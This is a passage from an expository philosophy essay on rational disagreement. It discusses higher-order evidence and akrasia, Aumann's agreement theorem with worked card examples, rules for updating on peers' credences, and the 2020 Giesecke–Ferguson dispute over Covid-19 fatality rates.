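Kelly used much the same continuum to argue for the opposite conclusion. He started from the judgment that a mathematician should lose confidence in her proof once the whole profession rejects it. Most people will find that easier to believe than Titelbaum's conclusion, which would allow the diner who got $43 to ignore 17 experts at mental arithmetic who all got $45.

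The continuum argument also has a gap, because the fixed point thesis forbids *false beliefs* about what the evidence required but allows uncertainty about it. Greg could suspend judgment about both the answer and what the evidence entailed, and continue to do so however many experts he met. It would be odd if 1,000 experts could never move him further than 100 did, but odder if they couldn't move him at all. Likewise, Aisha can lower her confidence to 0.5 while merely being unsure whether her instruments supported 0.99.

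Titelbaum isn't worried about how Greg can tell that he, rather than Ben, got the sum right. His rule applies only to people who judged the evidence correctly, and he thinks other rules should specify what the evidence supports. So his rule is a standard for judging Greg rather than advice that Greg and Ben could use to settle their dispute.

### Is akrasia always irrational?

The five-step argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must dispute either the Akratic Principle or the terms Titelbaum uses to state it.

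Brian Weatherson attacks a similar principle with the case of Frances, who correctly believes that you should lie if that is the only way to prevent a serious wrong. At university, brilliant followers of Kant give her arguments against lying that are much stronger than any she can offer for it. Then a man with an axe comes to the door and asks where her flatmate is. Weatherson thinks she should lie. He also thinks she should believe that lying is wrong, because she has excellent testimony that it is.

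Titelbaum replies that if the expertise of Frances's professors is a reason to believe what they say about lying, it is equally a reason to act on it. If rationality requires her to lie, whatever makes that so also counts against their testimony. His reply is fair, but it addresses a slightly different question, about what rationality requires. Weatherson's verdict that Frances should lie sounds like one about morality, and someone could do the morally right thing without being fully rational.

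Williamson's unmarked clock is a harder case. Chloe glances at a clock with one hand and no markings. The hand jumps from minute to minute, and she can't tell exactly where it points. Suppose that wherever it points, the rational credence is 0.6 for that minute and 0.2 for each of the two minutes beside it. The hand is at 20, so Chloe's credence in 20 should be 0.6. But she should also give a 0.4 chance to the hand being at 19 or 21, in which case the rational credence in 20 is only 0.2. Her best estimate of the rational credence in 20 is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.44, so she ought to have a credence of 0.6 while suspecting that it is too high.

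Some philosophers reject the example because they deny that anyone can be rationally unsure what their evidence is. Titelbaum sets it aside for a related reason. Chloe doesn't know which situation she is in, though she could know exactly what each position of the hand would require of her. The example therefore shows at most that mild akrasia can be rational when you can't tell what your evidence is. Aisha's case is different because she can read her gauges.

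Lasonen-Aarnio goes further and rejects every principle that ties what your evidence supports to what you believe about your own rationality. She accepts that something is wrong with Aisha if Aisha stays at 0.99. On her account, Aisha responds correctly to the instruments but shows a bad *disposition*, because people who ignore what look like conclusive reasons will often ignore reasons that really are conclusive. Similarly, a driver who runs a red light on an empty road may harm nobody, but we still wouldn't want to ride with him. This explains why we disapprove of Aisha without prohibiting akrasia. It resembles Williamson's view that a careful person can have an excuse for an unjustified belief, except that Lasonen-Aarnio faults the person's disposition rather than the belief.

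### Claire Field's three claims

Claire Field (2017), in *It's OK to Make Mistakes*, sets out the problem as three plausible claims that cannot all be true unless rationality can make inconsistent demands:

- The requirements of rationality apply to everyone in every situation.
- One of them is that if you believe rationality requires you to believe something, you should believe it.
- You can rationally make mistakes about any subject, including what rationality requires.

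Suppose a misleading but excellent teacher has given you a false belief about what rationality requires. According to the second claim, you should either bring your other beliefs into line with this false belief or give it up. Your evidence supports it, so you have little reason to give it up. But if you adjust the others to fit it, you will violate the real requirements, which still apply to you according to the first claim.

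Titelbaum gives up the third claim. Field asks what could make rationality so different from every other subject. The most obvious explanation is that everyone can work out what rationality requires by reflection, and that the justification they get this way outweighs any contrary evidence. Field finds this unsupported, since most recent philosophers who believe in justification by reflection alone think that other evidence can defeat it. Titelbaum also can't say that the requirements are too obvious to doubt. That might be true of some simple logical principles, but what rationality requires often depends on details of a person's situation and can be very hard to work out.

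She also criticizes Littlejohn's argument that being rational is a matter of competence in handling reasons, and that anyone with false beliefs about what rationality requires lacks this competence. She replies that if competence required *true* beliefs about what rationality requires, people whose beliefs were all perfectly rational would count as incompetent if they had no opinion on the matter. Hardly anyone would count as competent, since philosophers disagree about whether you should believe that your lottery ticket will lose, and about whether you should move towards a peer's view.

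Field's point about disagreement is awkward for Titelbaum too. If the fixed point thesis covers every truth about rationality that people could work out by reflection, then whichever side is wrong about uniqueness holds an irrational belief, however carefully it has argued. Titelbaum leaves room to soften this by restricting the thesis to sufficiently obvious truths, but the restricted thesis might not cover difficult disputes.

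Her criticism of his explanation doesn't affect the five-step argument, which doesn't depend on why the thesis is true. She admits that every way of rejecting the thesis is unintuitive. If people can make rational mistakes about rationality, then akrasia is sometimes rational, or the requirements don't apply to everyone, or they sometimes conflict.

### Two kinds of rationality

The conflict is easier to accept if "rational" can mean two things. Fogal and Worsnip distinguish *structural* rationality, which requires your attitudes to fit together, from *substantive* rationality, which requires them to respond correctly to your reasons.

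Their example is Tom, who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. He has also tried to fly several times and believes that he can't. His belief that he is Superman goes against his evidence, and his three beliefs are inconsistent with each other. The inconsistency is a different kind of mistake, because his evidence strongly supports his belief that he can't fly. His brother Tim also thinks he is Superman, but concludes that he can fly. Tim has more beliefs that go against the evidence than Tom does, but his beliefs fit together better. It is hard to say which brother is more rational without specifying which kind of rationality we mean.

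Aisha faces a similar choice:

| Aisha's response | Matches what the instruments support? | Takes the altitude seriously? | Do her beliefs fit together? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drops to 0.5 and doubts her reasoning | no | yes | yes |
| Stays at 0.99 and thinks this is rational | yes | no | yes |
| Stays at 0.99 and thinks this is probably not rational | yes | yes | no |

Those who favor 0.5 will object to the first column, because they think Aisha's confidence should match *all* her evidence, including the altitude. Worsnip accepts that level-splitting Aisha believes what her evidence supports. In his view, she is substantively rational but structurally irrational, and if she drops to 0.5 to make her beliefs fit together, she stops following her evidence about the fuel.

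This affects Titelbaum's argument, which relies on the single word "permissible". If it means "substantively rational", Worsnip can reject the Akratic Principle, because a set of attitudes can be akratic and still follow the evidence. If it means "free of every kind of flaw", as Titelbaum intends, the principle is much more plausible, but Aisha may then have no permissible option. Titelbaum allows that such situations, which he calls rational dilemmas, could exist. In a rational dilemma his thesis is trivially true, because there is no flawless set of attitudes that could include a mistaken belief about rationality. That belief might still be the one the evidence best supports.

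Aisha meets the loose standard if she lowers her confidence to 0.5. She fails it if she splits levels, because her beliefs then don't fit together, or if she dismisses the altitude, because that is careless. Whether she meets the correct-support standard depends on whether her altitude changes what her total evidence supports, which is the original question.

### When rational ideals conflict

Christensen accepts that Aisha can't satisfy every rational ideal, but still thinks that dropping to about 0.5 is the best she can do. He gives a parallel case of disagreement, in which he is very confident of three claims and correctly sees that together they entail a fourth. A friend who is equally good at logic accepts the three claims but denies that the fourth follows. Christensen thinks he should move to a middling credence in the fourth.

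This breaks the laws of probability. If his credence in each of the three claims is 0.99, his credence in anything they jointly entail should be at least 0.97. He could make 0.5 coherent by lowering his credence in each claim to about 0.83, but neither he nor his friend has any reason to doubt those claims. Christensen calls evidence like the friend's opinion *rationally toxic*, because the most rational response to it violates a rational ideal. Some philosophers treat this as a reason to reject conciliationism. Christensen replies that other evidence of our own failings has the same effect, such as learning that you have been given a drug that distorts your judgment.

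He still has to explain what makes one flawed response better than another. Schoenfield's work suggests an answer. If you need to leave the house at 10:30 but always run late, "leave at 10:30" is the best plan to *follow*, while "leave at 10" may be the best plan to *make*. Similarly, the best plan for Aisha to follow is to believe what the instruments support. But a pilot who makes that plan at high altitude will carry it out correctly only half the time, so she may do better to plan to suspend judgment.

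Horowitz objects that if we judge plans by their results, "have a sandwich before reasoning" might be an excellent plan, though skipping lunch isn't irrational. The best plan may also differ from person to person. If a pilot is so stubborn that she will abandon any plan to doubt herself, it may be pointless for her to make one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nick Leonard agrees with Christensen that the norms conflict, but argues that it is indeterminate what Aisha should believe.

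Knoks (2021), in *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic*, also sees a clash between two widely accepted requirements, but argues that we can treat them as conflicting ideals without accepting that people like Aisha face a dilemma. You can fall short of an ideal without doing anything you should not do.

If Christensen is right, Greg and Ben should both suspend judgment about their sum. Greg, who had reasoned well, then falls short of the ideal of believing what his evidence entails, but only because he has responded well to misleading news about himself. Ben had already fallen short of it by reasoning badly before they spoke. Neither of them is rational now if being rational requires meeting every ideal, but both responded rationally to the disagreement if it means responding in the best way to what one has learned.

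## Two Bayesians with the same starting point: the theorem against agreeing to disagree

Aisha and Greg had reason to doubt their own reasoning. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved a theorem about people who have no such doubts. Suppose that two people start with the same credences and reason perfectly from whatever they learn afterwards. They may disagree at first, but once it is common knowledge how confident each is of some claim, they must be equally confident. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. The theorem holds even if they have quite different evidence and neither tells the other what it is.

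### Ann, Bob and the four cards

A person's *prior* is their credence before they receive some evidence, and their *posterior* is their credence afterwards. Ruth, the juror, had a prior of 0.5 and a posterior of 0.80 after one piece of evidence. Bayesians get from the prior to the posterior by *conditionalization*. In the simplest case, this means discarding the possibilities that the evidence rules out and scaling up the probabilities of the rest.

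A fact is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. If a waiter drops a tray in front of you and a friend while you are looking at each other, it is common knowledge that he dropped it. If you each see it from a different room, you may both know about it without either of you knowing that the other does.

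Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. He used an example with four equally likely possibilities to show that it is not enough for each person to know the other's posterior.

Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Ann and Bob want to know whether it is an end card, meaning the 1 or the 4. Ann learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is the 4. Each knows what sort of information the other gets. Suppose the card is the 1. Ann knows that it is 1 or 2, so her credence that it is an end card is 1/2. Bob knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3.

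Before they speak, each can work out the other's credence. Ann knows that the card isn't the 4, so she knows that Bob's credence is 1/3. Bob knows that Ann's is 1/2, because it would be 1/2 whether the card was low or high. But for all Bob knows, the card is the 3. Ann would then know only that it was the 3 or the 4, so she couldn't tell whether Bob's credence was 1/3 or 1. So Bob doesn't know that Ann knows his credence, which means his credence isn't common knowledge.

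Now they take turns announcing their credences:

| Speaker | Credence | What the other person learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 1/2 | Nothing, since she would have said this whatever the card was |
| Bob | 1/3 | The card isn't the 4, which Ann already knew |
| Ann | 1/2 | The card isn't the 3 |
| Bob | 1/2 | Nothing new |

Ann changes Bob's mind just by repeating her probability. If the card had been the 3, she would have learned from Bob's announcement that it wasn't the 4, and her probability would have dropped to 0. It didn't, so Bob knows that the card is 1 or 2 and changes his own probability to 1/2.

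The theorem's proof rests on a simple fact about averages. If every class in a school is 40% girls, the whole school is 40% girls. If every pupil also takes a school bus, the buses can't all be 30% girls, because then the whole school would be 30% girls.

Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's credence in a claim is *p* and Bob's is *q*. Then there is a set of possibilities, including the actual one, in all of which Ann's credence is *p*, Bob's is *q*, and neither of them considers anything outside the set possible. Ann's information divides this set into groups, and the claim has probability *p* in each group, so it has probability *p* in the whole set. Bob's information divides the same set into different groups, in each of which the claim has probability *q*, so by the same reasoning it has probability *q* in the whole set. Since Ann and Bob started with the same probabilities, *p*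 equals *q*.

After Ann and Bob have talked, the set contains cards 1 and 2. Before they talked, there was no such set, because it would have had to include card 3, which Bob couldn't rule out, and therefore card 4, which Ann couldn't have ruled out if the card had been 3. But if the card were 4, Bob's credence would be 1 rather than 1/3.

### How long does it take to agree?

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that conversations like Ann and Bob's always end in agreement if the two people have the same prior, there are finitely many things each might learn, and they keep announcing and revising their credences. However, for any number of rounds, there is a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting credences until the last round, when they agree.

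Two Bayesians who come to agree by exchanging credences may not agree on the credence they would have reached by sharing their evidence. Suppose Ann and Bob each toss a fair coin in private and want to know whether the two coins match. Whatever they see, each has a credence of 1/2, so they agree immediately and have nothing to revise. If they had told each other how their coins landed, they would have known the answer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that cases like this are rare.

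They don't have to meet in the middle either. In another of Aumann's examples, two people predicting the next toss of a possibly biased coin start by treating every degree of bias as equally likely. One has seen a single toss land heads, which gives her a credence of 2/3 in heads. The other has seen a single toss land tails, which gives him 1/3. If they know they each saw one toss, they both move to 1/2. But his credence would also have been 1/3 if he had seen one head in four tosses. Together they would then have seen two heads in five tosses, which supports a credence of 3/7, or about 0.43. That is closer to his opinion than to hers because he had more evidence.

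The results in *The Complexity of Agreement*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, suggest that running out of time doesn't explain why sensible people disagree, though he had suspected it did. Suppose two people with the same prior want their credences to be within ε of each other, and will accept a probability δ of failing. Aaronson proved that they need at most 1/(δε²) messages, however much each of them knows. To come within 0.25 of each other with a probability of 3/4, they need at most 64. To come within 0.1 with a probability of 0.9, they need at most 1,000.

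The proof that there is a limit uses the square of a person's credence, averaged over all possibilities and weighted by the shared prior. This average tends to rise as the person learns more, because evidence pushes credences towards 0 or 1, but it can never exceed 1. As long as the two people are still too far apart too often, each message raises the listener's average above the speaker's by more than δε². The listener then speaks, and the other person's average rises above the listener's by more than δε². After 1/(δε²) messages, the average would have to exceed 1.

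Aaronson also points out how strange these conversations are. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. If they meet the theorem's conditions, she should expect him to move to 90% on average, perhaps ending up at 85% or 95%, rather than to the 10% or 15% she might ordinarily hope for. The card example works the same way. After Bob says 1/3, he expects Ann to say 1/2 if the card is the 1 or 2, and 0 if it is the 3, which averages to 1/3. People in real arguments rarely expect to persuade each other like this.

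### Where do priors come from?

The theorem doesn't apply to Ruth and Omar, because they started with different credences. A permissivist about starting points can therefore accept the theorem but deny that it shows much about disagreement.

Aumann took the assumption of a common prior from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people's probabilities should differ only if their information does. Aumann conceded that his theorem might count against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily". But he didn't think this was conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic biases. Mailath and Samuelson, in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, conclude from the theorem that different information can't by itself explain lasting disagreement. They study people who simplify a hopelessly complex world by dividing it up according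 to the factors that matter most.

Aaronson reports that Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson defend the common prior by asking what could have made two people's priors different. If the cause was that they went to different schools, then they had the same prior before school, and their schooling was just more information. If we keep going back, we may have to attribute the difference to their DNA at conception. It is hard to stay confident in an opinion if you think you would have believed the opposite with different genes. Hanson adds that you could have a "pre-prior", a set of probabilities for which prior you would end up with, and that it would give you no reason to favor the one you got.

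Aaronson replies that a Sunday school teacher is helping to give five-year-olds a prior in the first place; the children aren't updating a shared prior about all possible religions. Whether or not people share a prior, it is hard to say what the right one would be. If it came from human biology, an intelligent extraterrestrial would have a different one, and Hanson's question would arise again about the two species. If it came from mathematics, we might favor whatever a short computer program could produce, but a program's length depends on the programming language. Aaronson thinks you can work out what you would believe with another person's prior without being obliged to believe it, though he doesn't conclude that every prior is rational.

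Hanson, like White in the argument about the pills, asks why you should trust a belief that you might easily not have had. His argument gives you a reason to be uneasy about your prior, but it doesn't provide a replacement, because two people could also have different pre-priors.

### When one person might not be listening

Even with a common prior, the theorem needs more than its short statement suggests. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four assumptions in Aumann's proof that are easy to miss. Each of the following has to be common knowledge:

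- which prior the two people share
- that both of them update by conditionalization
- that whenever either of them knows something, they know that they know it
- that they update only on truths.

Lederman shows that if any one of these four things is not common knowledge, two people can share a prior, have common knowledge of each other's credences, and still disagree. This can happen even when all four are true, as long as someone isn't sure that they are.

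A small change to the card example shows how this can happen. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 50% chance that Ann is ignoring what he says. When she repeats 1/2, he cannot rule out the 3, because she would also repeat it if she were ignoring him. The 1 and the 2 are now each twice as likely as the 3, so Bob's credence that it is an end card is 2/5. Ann was listening, but she knows that the card is 1 or 2, so she stays at 1/2. Further announcements would not change either credence, and both of them know it. They have agreed to disagree, although they started with the same prior and neither has made a mistake.

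Other assumptions matter less. The standard model assumes that people who don't know something know that they don't know it, but Samet extended the theorem to cases where people are unaware of their own ignorance.

The assumption of flawless reasoning is harder to relax in practice. If the world can differ in 10,000 yes-or-no ways, a perfect Bayesian must assign a probability to each of 2^10,000 possibilities. Aaronson proved that people with limited computing power can imitate a conversation between perfect Bayesians so well that no observer could tell the difference. The calculation required doesn't depend on how much they know, but it grows so steeply as they try to get closer that he calls the method impractical.

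### Does persistent disagreement show that someone is irrational?

Hanson, who criticized van Inwagen for disagreeing with Lewis, relies on theorems of this kind. In *On Disagreement, Again*, he says that rational people with the same prior can't even foresee which way they will disagree. You could not tell such a person, "I expect your next estimate of the chance of rain to be higher than the one I just gave you." If you can foresee this, one of you is not taking the other seriously enough, and Hanson calls that person stubbornly irrational.

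He also gives an informal version. Suppose you and someone equally clever and well qualified have independently reached different conclusions. Each of you may know things the other doesn't, so as you talk, you should expect your views to move closer together, somewhere between where you both started. You may reply that the other person is biased, but you would probably think so even if you were both equally biased, because other people's biases are easier to notice than your own. If you hold firm because you do better on some measure of knowledge or intelligence, Hanson suggests checking whether you reliably defer to people who do better than you on the same measure.

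The test is good, and most people would probably fail it. But the theorem doesn't support the charge of irrationality as directly as Hanson suggests. In the changed card example, neither Ann nor Bob is stubborn, yet Bob knows that his credence will stay below Ann's because he suspects that she might be. People often have grounds for suspecting each other of not listening, so two reasonable people could keep disagreeing for this reason alone.

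An outsider also cannot detect irrationality just by reading a transcript. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves that nearly any finite list of credences could be the start of a rational conversation. Two people could both say 1/4 twice and then both say 3/4. One could be 99.9999% sure of something and, in her next turn, equally sure of the opposite. The only exception is that if one person is absolutely certain, the other has to agree at once. This result limits the suggestion in *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Leifer and Duarte, 2022) that if people still disagree after enough rounds of honest exchange, at least one of them may not be rational. However, the proof works by inventing suitable evidence for each person, and in most real arguments that evidence would be far-fetched. A long disagreement can therefore be good evidence that somebody is being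 unreasonable, though it is not proof.

In the same post, Hanson weighs this theory against examples in which disagreement seems reasonable and settles on a position in between. He thinks you may disagree with most people who are as expert as you if you can identify a particularly strong way the topic damages their thinking. For example, his wife sometimes wakes him to say he is snoring, and he denies it, half asleep. She can ignore his denial because she is awake and he isn't. Conciliationists can accept this, since her reason for discounting his opinion doesn't depend on whether he was snoring. Hanson also allows more disagreement from specialists who know a great deal but lack credentials.

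He extends the exception to people whose beliefs bring them social approval, and he includes most religious believers among them. This case is much less clear than the snoring case, because believers have a better reply than sleepers usually do. He mentions that the most accomplished intellectuals tend to be atheists, so a believer could say that intellectuals gain approval by being atheists.

### "But reasonable people do disagree"

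The person who defended van Inwagen in nine steps used Hanson's argument against Bayesianism. He said that if Bayesianism is the right account of how people should reason, people can't reasonably disagree, but they do reasonably disagree, so Bayesianism is wrong. Another commenter answered that although we can observe people disagreeing, we can't simply observe that they are being reasonable. Many well-known fallacies feel reasonable to the people who commit them.

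Others have used the same premise to reject different assumptions. Lederman quotes Stephen Morris, who argues that we should reject the common prior because apparently rational people often disagree in public. Lederman also describes a version against uniqueness. Scientists debate for decades, and jurors discuss a verdict at length, so they seem to have common knowledge of each other's opinions. If uniqueness were true, they would have the same prior and would have to agree. Yet they often disagree, and it seems wrong to call them irrational.

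Even if we grant that these people are rational, we can't tell from the theorem which of its assumptions to give up. Subjective Bayesians already allow people to have different priors, so they can accept that people reasonably disagree and still be Bayesians. Lederman's examples show that defenders of uniqueness can accept reasonable disagreement too, because scientists may share a prior without this being common knowledge.

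The argument also uses "reasonable" in two ways. People obviously can disagree reasonably by the loose standard, but the theorem is about people who never make a mistake. The scientists or jurors would refute one of its assumptions only if they were rational by a much stricter standard, and it is far from obvious that they are. Ann and Bob meet even the true-reasons standard when they first disagree, since each relies only on what they know about the card.

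### Does the theorem apply to arithmetic and metaphysics?

The laws of probability assign every truth of logic or mathematics a probability of 1. A perfect Bayesian who has seen a restaurant bill is therefore certain what each share comes to, and two perfect Bayesians who have seen it could never disagree about the shares. Real diners do disagree because they analyze the same information differently, which the original theorem does not allow for. If claims about free will are also necessarily true or necessarily false, the theorem does not allow for van Inwagen's disagreement with Lewis either.

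Hanson's remedy, proposed in his exchange with van Inwagen's defender, is to add "impossible possible worlds" to the model, including one where the bill is the same but each share is $45. Your calculation is then evidence about which of these worlds is actual, and the more carefully you calculate, the better the evidence. Your friend's different answer is evidence that you may have miscalculated. Hanson thinks the usual theorems still hold in this larger model.

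The remedy works well for the bill. In effect, you apply it when you use your record of past disagreements to decide that $43 and $45 are equally likely. But although it allows you and your friend to make mistakes in arithmetic, it still requires you both to reason perfectly about how likely those mistakes are, and to have the same prior for worlds that can't exist.

Van Inwagen's defender objected that someone's opinion is evidence only if something connects it to the truth, as your eyes connect you to the quad, and he saw no such connection in metaphysics. The objection fails for necessary truths in general, since your friend's answer to a sum is excellent evidence. It is more plausible for metaphysics, where nobody has checked how often philosophers' hunches are right. But if nothing connects Lewis's hunch about free will to the truth, it is hard to see what connects van Inwagen's, so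 the objection gives van Inwagen as much reason to doubt himself as to ignore Lewis.

### Averaging credences or multiplying odds

The theorem implies that perfect reasoners will end up with the same credence, but it doesn't provide a simple rule for responding when a peer tells you theirs. Splitting the difference is a simple rule, but one of its faults is that the result depends on the order in which you meet people. Suppose your credence is 0.8. If you meet someone at 0.4 and then someone at 0.2, you move to 0.6 and then to 0.4. If you meet them in the reverse order, you move to 0.5 and then to 0.45. The order isn't evidence about the question, so it shouldn't matter. You could avoid this by keeping count of the opinions you have already included and giving each equal weight, which would bring you to about 0.47 in either order.

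Another fault is harder to repair. Mulligan's *The Epistemology of Disagreement: Why Not Bayesianism?* (2019) cites Jehle and Fitelson among several philosophers who argue that the equal weight view is incompatible with Bayesianism, for example because it violates conditionalization. If Ruth and Omar average their starting credences of 0.5 and 0.1, they both get 0.3, and evidence that is four times as likely if the accused is guilty then takes them to 0.63. If they hear the evidence first, they reach 0.80 and 0.31, which average to 0.55. The result depends on whether they average before or after hearing the evidence, even though their starting credences and the evidence are the same.

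Averaging also can't raise the confidence of two people who already agree. If you and a friend both have a credence of 0.8, you both stay there. In 2016, Easwaran and his co-authors proposed a rule that avoids this, called *Upco*, short for "updating on the credences of others". In effect, you multiply your odds by the other person's. A credence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1, so multiplying the two gives 16 to 1, or a credence of about 0.94. The table compares the two rules.

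| Your credence, and the opinions you hear | Averaging | Multiplying odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8, then 0.4, then 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.8, then 0.2, then 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.8, then 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.3, then 0.9999 | 0.65 | 0.9998 |

Multiplying the odds is exactly right if you both started from an even prior and then got independent evidence. A different prior can change the answer. If you both started at 0.8, neither of you has learned anything on balance, and you should stay at 0.8. If you both started at 0.9, each of you has found evidence against the claim, and you should drop to 0.64.

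Independence matters just as much. Mulligan describes three professional gamblers with equally good records at picking winning horses. Two of them look at the horses on the morning of the race, and the third uses a mathematical system. If all three start from an even prior and reach 0.8 confidence in the same horse, either of the first two should become more confident on hearing from the third. But if the two who look at the horses always notice the same things, hearing from each other should leave them at 0.8. Peers in Kelly's sense have the same evidence, like the historians with their file. If the historians multiplied their odds, they would count the file twice.

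### A friend who is always certain

Mulligan thinks philosophers have been wrong to pick a steadfast or conciliatory rule and apply it to every case. He proposes that you treat the other person's stated credence as data and apply Bayes's rule to it. You ask how likely they would be to state that credence if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. If they would be three times as likely to state it if the claim were true, you multiply your odds by three. If they would be equally likely either way, you leave your odds unchanged. The same method covers experts and beginners as well as peers, and you can allow for people who copy each other. Under suitable assumptions, it gives a weighted average of the credences.

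In *The Rational Response to Excessive Confidence*, Mulligan (2026) applies the method to people who are sure, or almost sure, that they are right, and argues that existing conciliatory rules fail in such cases. The last row of the table shows an example, in which your credence is 0.3 and a friend says she is 99.99% sure. If you multiply your odds by hers, you become almost as sure as she is. If she said 100%, you would have to become certain, as in the conversations that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis describe. Becoming certain is sensible only if people never claim certainty by mistake.

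Suppose your friend often says she is 99.99% sure, and you know she says it about 30% of the true claims you discuss and 10% of the false ones. She is then three times as likely to say it about a true claim as about a false one. Hearing her say it moves your odds from 3:7 to 9:7, which raises your credence from 0.3 to about 0.56 rather than to her 99.99%.

This is better than either rule in the table, but you have to know a lot about your friend to use it. Mulligan admits that estimating these likelihoods can be onerous, especially with several people.

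Mulligan's 2019 version of the rule also has you take your own credence at face value. Suppose you and your friend are both prone to overconfidence. You are 99% sure a claim is true and she is 99% sure it is false, but each of you is right only 75% of the time when you are that confident. If you correct for her overconfidence but not your own, you divide your odds of 99 to 1 by three and stay 97% sure. She does the same and stays 97% sure of the opposite. To avoid this, you have to treat your own credence as unreliable evidence too. If you both start from even odds and your errors are independent of hers, your opinion multiplies the odds by three and hers divides them by three, so you should both end at 50%.

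## Lockdowns and abortion: disputes outside the thought experiments

Mulligan's rule works only if you know how often someone is right when they sound certain. In April 2020, few people knew this about Johan Giesecke or Neil Ferguson, two eminent epidemiologists who disagreed in public about Covid-19. Giesecke, a former state epidemiologist of Sweden, told the website UnHerd that the evidence did not support lockdowns and that governments should protect only the old and frail. He thought about 0.1% of infected people died, and that antibody tests would show that at least half the people in Britain and Sweden had already been infected. Ferguson, whose team at Imperial College London had forecast about 500,000 British deaths if the government did nothing, replied later that month. According to UnHerd (2020), he put the fatality rate at 0.8% to 0.9% and said shielding the elderly while reopening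 would still lead to more than 100,000 deaths.

Giesecke's main reason was that the official figures missed most infections. In June 2020, he explained to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that many sick people never saw a doctor, so researchers were dividing the deaths by too few cases (*UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks*, 2020). If 10 out of 1,000 diagnosed patients die, the disease seems to kill 1% of the people who catch it. But if another 9,000 people caught it and recovered without being diagnosed, it kills only 0.1%. He added that experts almost always overestimate how severe a new disease is.

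Ferguson's side had tried to allow for this. At a hearing recorded in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *The science of Covid-19* (2020), he said that British modelers relied mostly on data from China early on. A colleague from another university said that his team and Ferguson's had independently estimated that 0.5% to 1% of all infections, including undiagnosed ones, would be fatal.

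The death count alone could not show who was right. By June, the official British toll was just over 40,000, in a population of about 67 million. If the virus killed 0.1% of the people it infected, about 40 million people had caught it, or 60% of the population, which is roughly what Giesecke expected. If it killed 0.85%, fewer than 5 million had caught it, or 7%. Antibody surveys were needed to tell which was right. A year later, Sayers (2021) reported that surveys kept finding far fewer past infections than Giesecke predicted, and that the fatality rate in countries like Britain and Sweden was between 0.5% and 0.9%.

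Ferguson was therefore much closer on the fatality rate, but he also made mistakes. In March 2020, he told the House of Commons committee that British deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000. He later explained that many more infections had arrived from Italy and Spain than he had estimated, and that about half the deaths were related to care homes, which he had assumed the government would shield.

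Giesecke admitted to Sayers that he had overestimated how fast the virus would spread, had expected countries' results to be more similar, and had not foreseen a vaccine within a year. But he still thought Sweden had been right to rely mainly on voluntary measures. Björkman, Gisslén and colleagues (2023), in *The Swedish COVID-19 approach*, report that Sweden had fewer excess deaths per person from 2020 to 2022 than most high-income countries. Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025), in *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, quote research that found stricter measures would have significantly reduced the human toll in Sweden. Both findings could be true, since Sweden could have done better than most high-income countries and still have done worse than it would have with stricter measures.

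Part of the dispute lay outside epidemiology. Ferguson told the House of Lords committee that the Swedish government's scientists had reached a different conclusion from "quite similar science". Another modeler, Matt Keeling, said that the choice depended on whether you expected a vaccine soon and on how you weighed the economy against the disease. The expectation about a vaccine is a prediction that events can show to be wrong, but how to weigh the economy against the disease is a question of values. Sayers (2020) suspected that even readers who followed the figures would side with one man or the other partly because of their attitudes to risk, mortality and authority.

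### Should either man have changed his mind?

If Giesecke and Ferguson had split the difference between their estimates of the fatality rate, 0.1% and 0.85%, both would have settled on a little under 0.5%. Giesecke would have moved much closer to the later estimates, and Ferguson would have moved from inside their range to just below it. Neither man did this. According to The Daily Wire, Giesecke told a Swedish newspaper after Ferguson's reply that the rate might still be as low as 0.1%.

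Cocchiaro and Trpin use this dispute to illustrate a conflict between many epistemologists, who think that peers should conciliate, and philosophers of science, who often defend researchers who persist. They first argue that scientists can't easily escape the demand to conciliate. Scientists with different training and methods can still be peers if their track records are similar. And like the detectives Bruno and Callie, they can have a reason for doubt even if the evidence permits both opinions.

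Ferguson said that most epidemiologists agreed with him, which could have justified him in keeping his view. Cocchiaro and Trpin doubt that he could have known this in April 2020, when many of the relevant papers had not yet gone through peer review. He may have been thinking of the epidemiologists he knew, who may have shared his background and so not reached their opinions independently. And if he was right about the majority, only he would have been justified in not changing his mind, while Giesecke would have had even more reason to change his.

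However, science seems to benefit from stubborn people. The chemist Joseph Priestley defended the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston long after the evidence was against it. Cocchiaro and Trpin cite computer models by Kevin Zollman in which scientists who resist strong evidence prolong disagreement and so stop the community from settling on a mistake. Scientists who care more about credit than truth can also help, because some of them will work on unpopular theories where they have fewer rivals.

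Cocchiaro and Trpin don't think either norm applies in every case. Two friends who disagree about whether a distant car, now gone, was a Jeep or a Land Rover should both become less confident. But if two research teams disagree about what causes a rare disease, it may be better for each to pursue its own theory until there is more evidence. They conclude that Giesecke and Ferguson may well have been rational to hold firm, but add that when governments are listening to scientists, the scientists should also consider the consequences of persisting.

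The prospect of more evidence is a good reason to keep investigating, but less clearly a reason to stay confident in the meantime. Antibody surveys were on their way in April 2020, and both men could have waited for the results with more doubt than they expressed.

### Pursuing a theory without believing it

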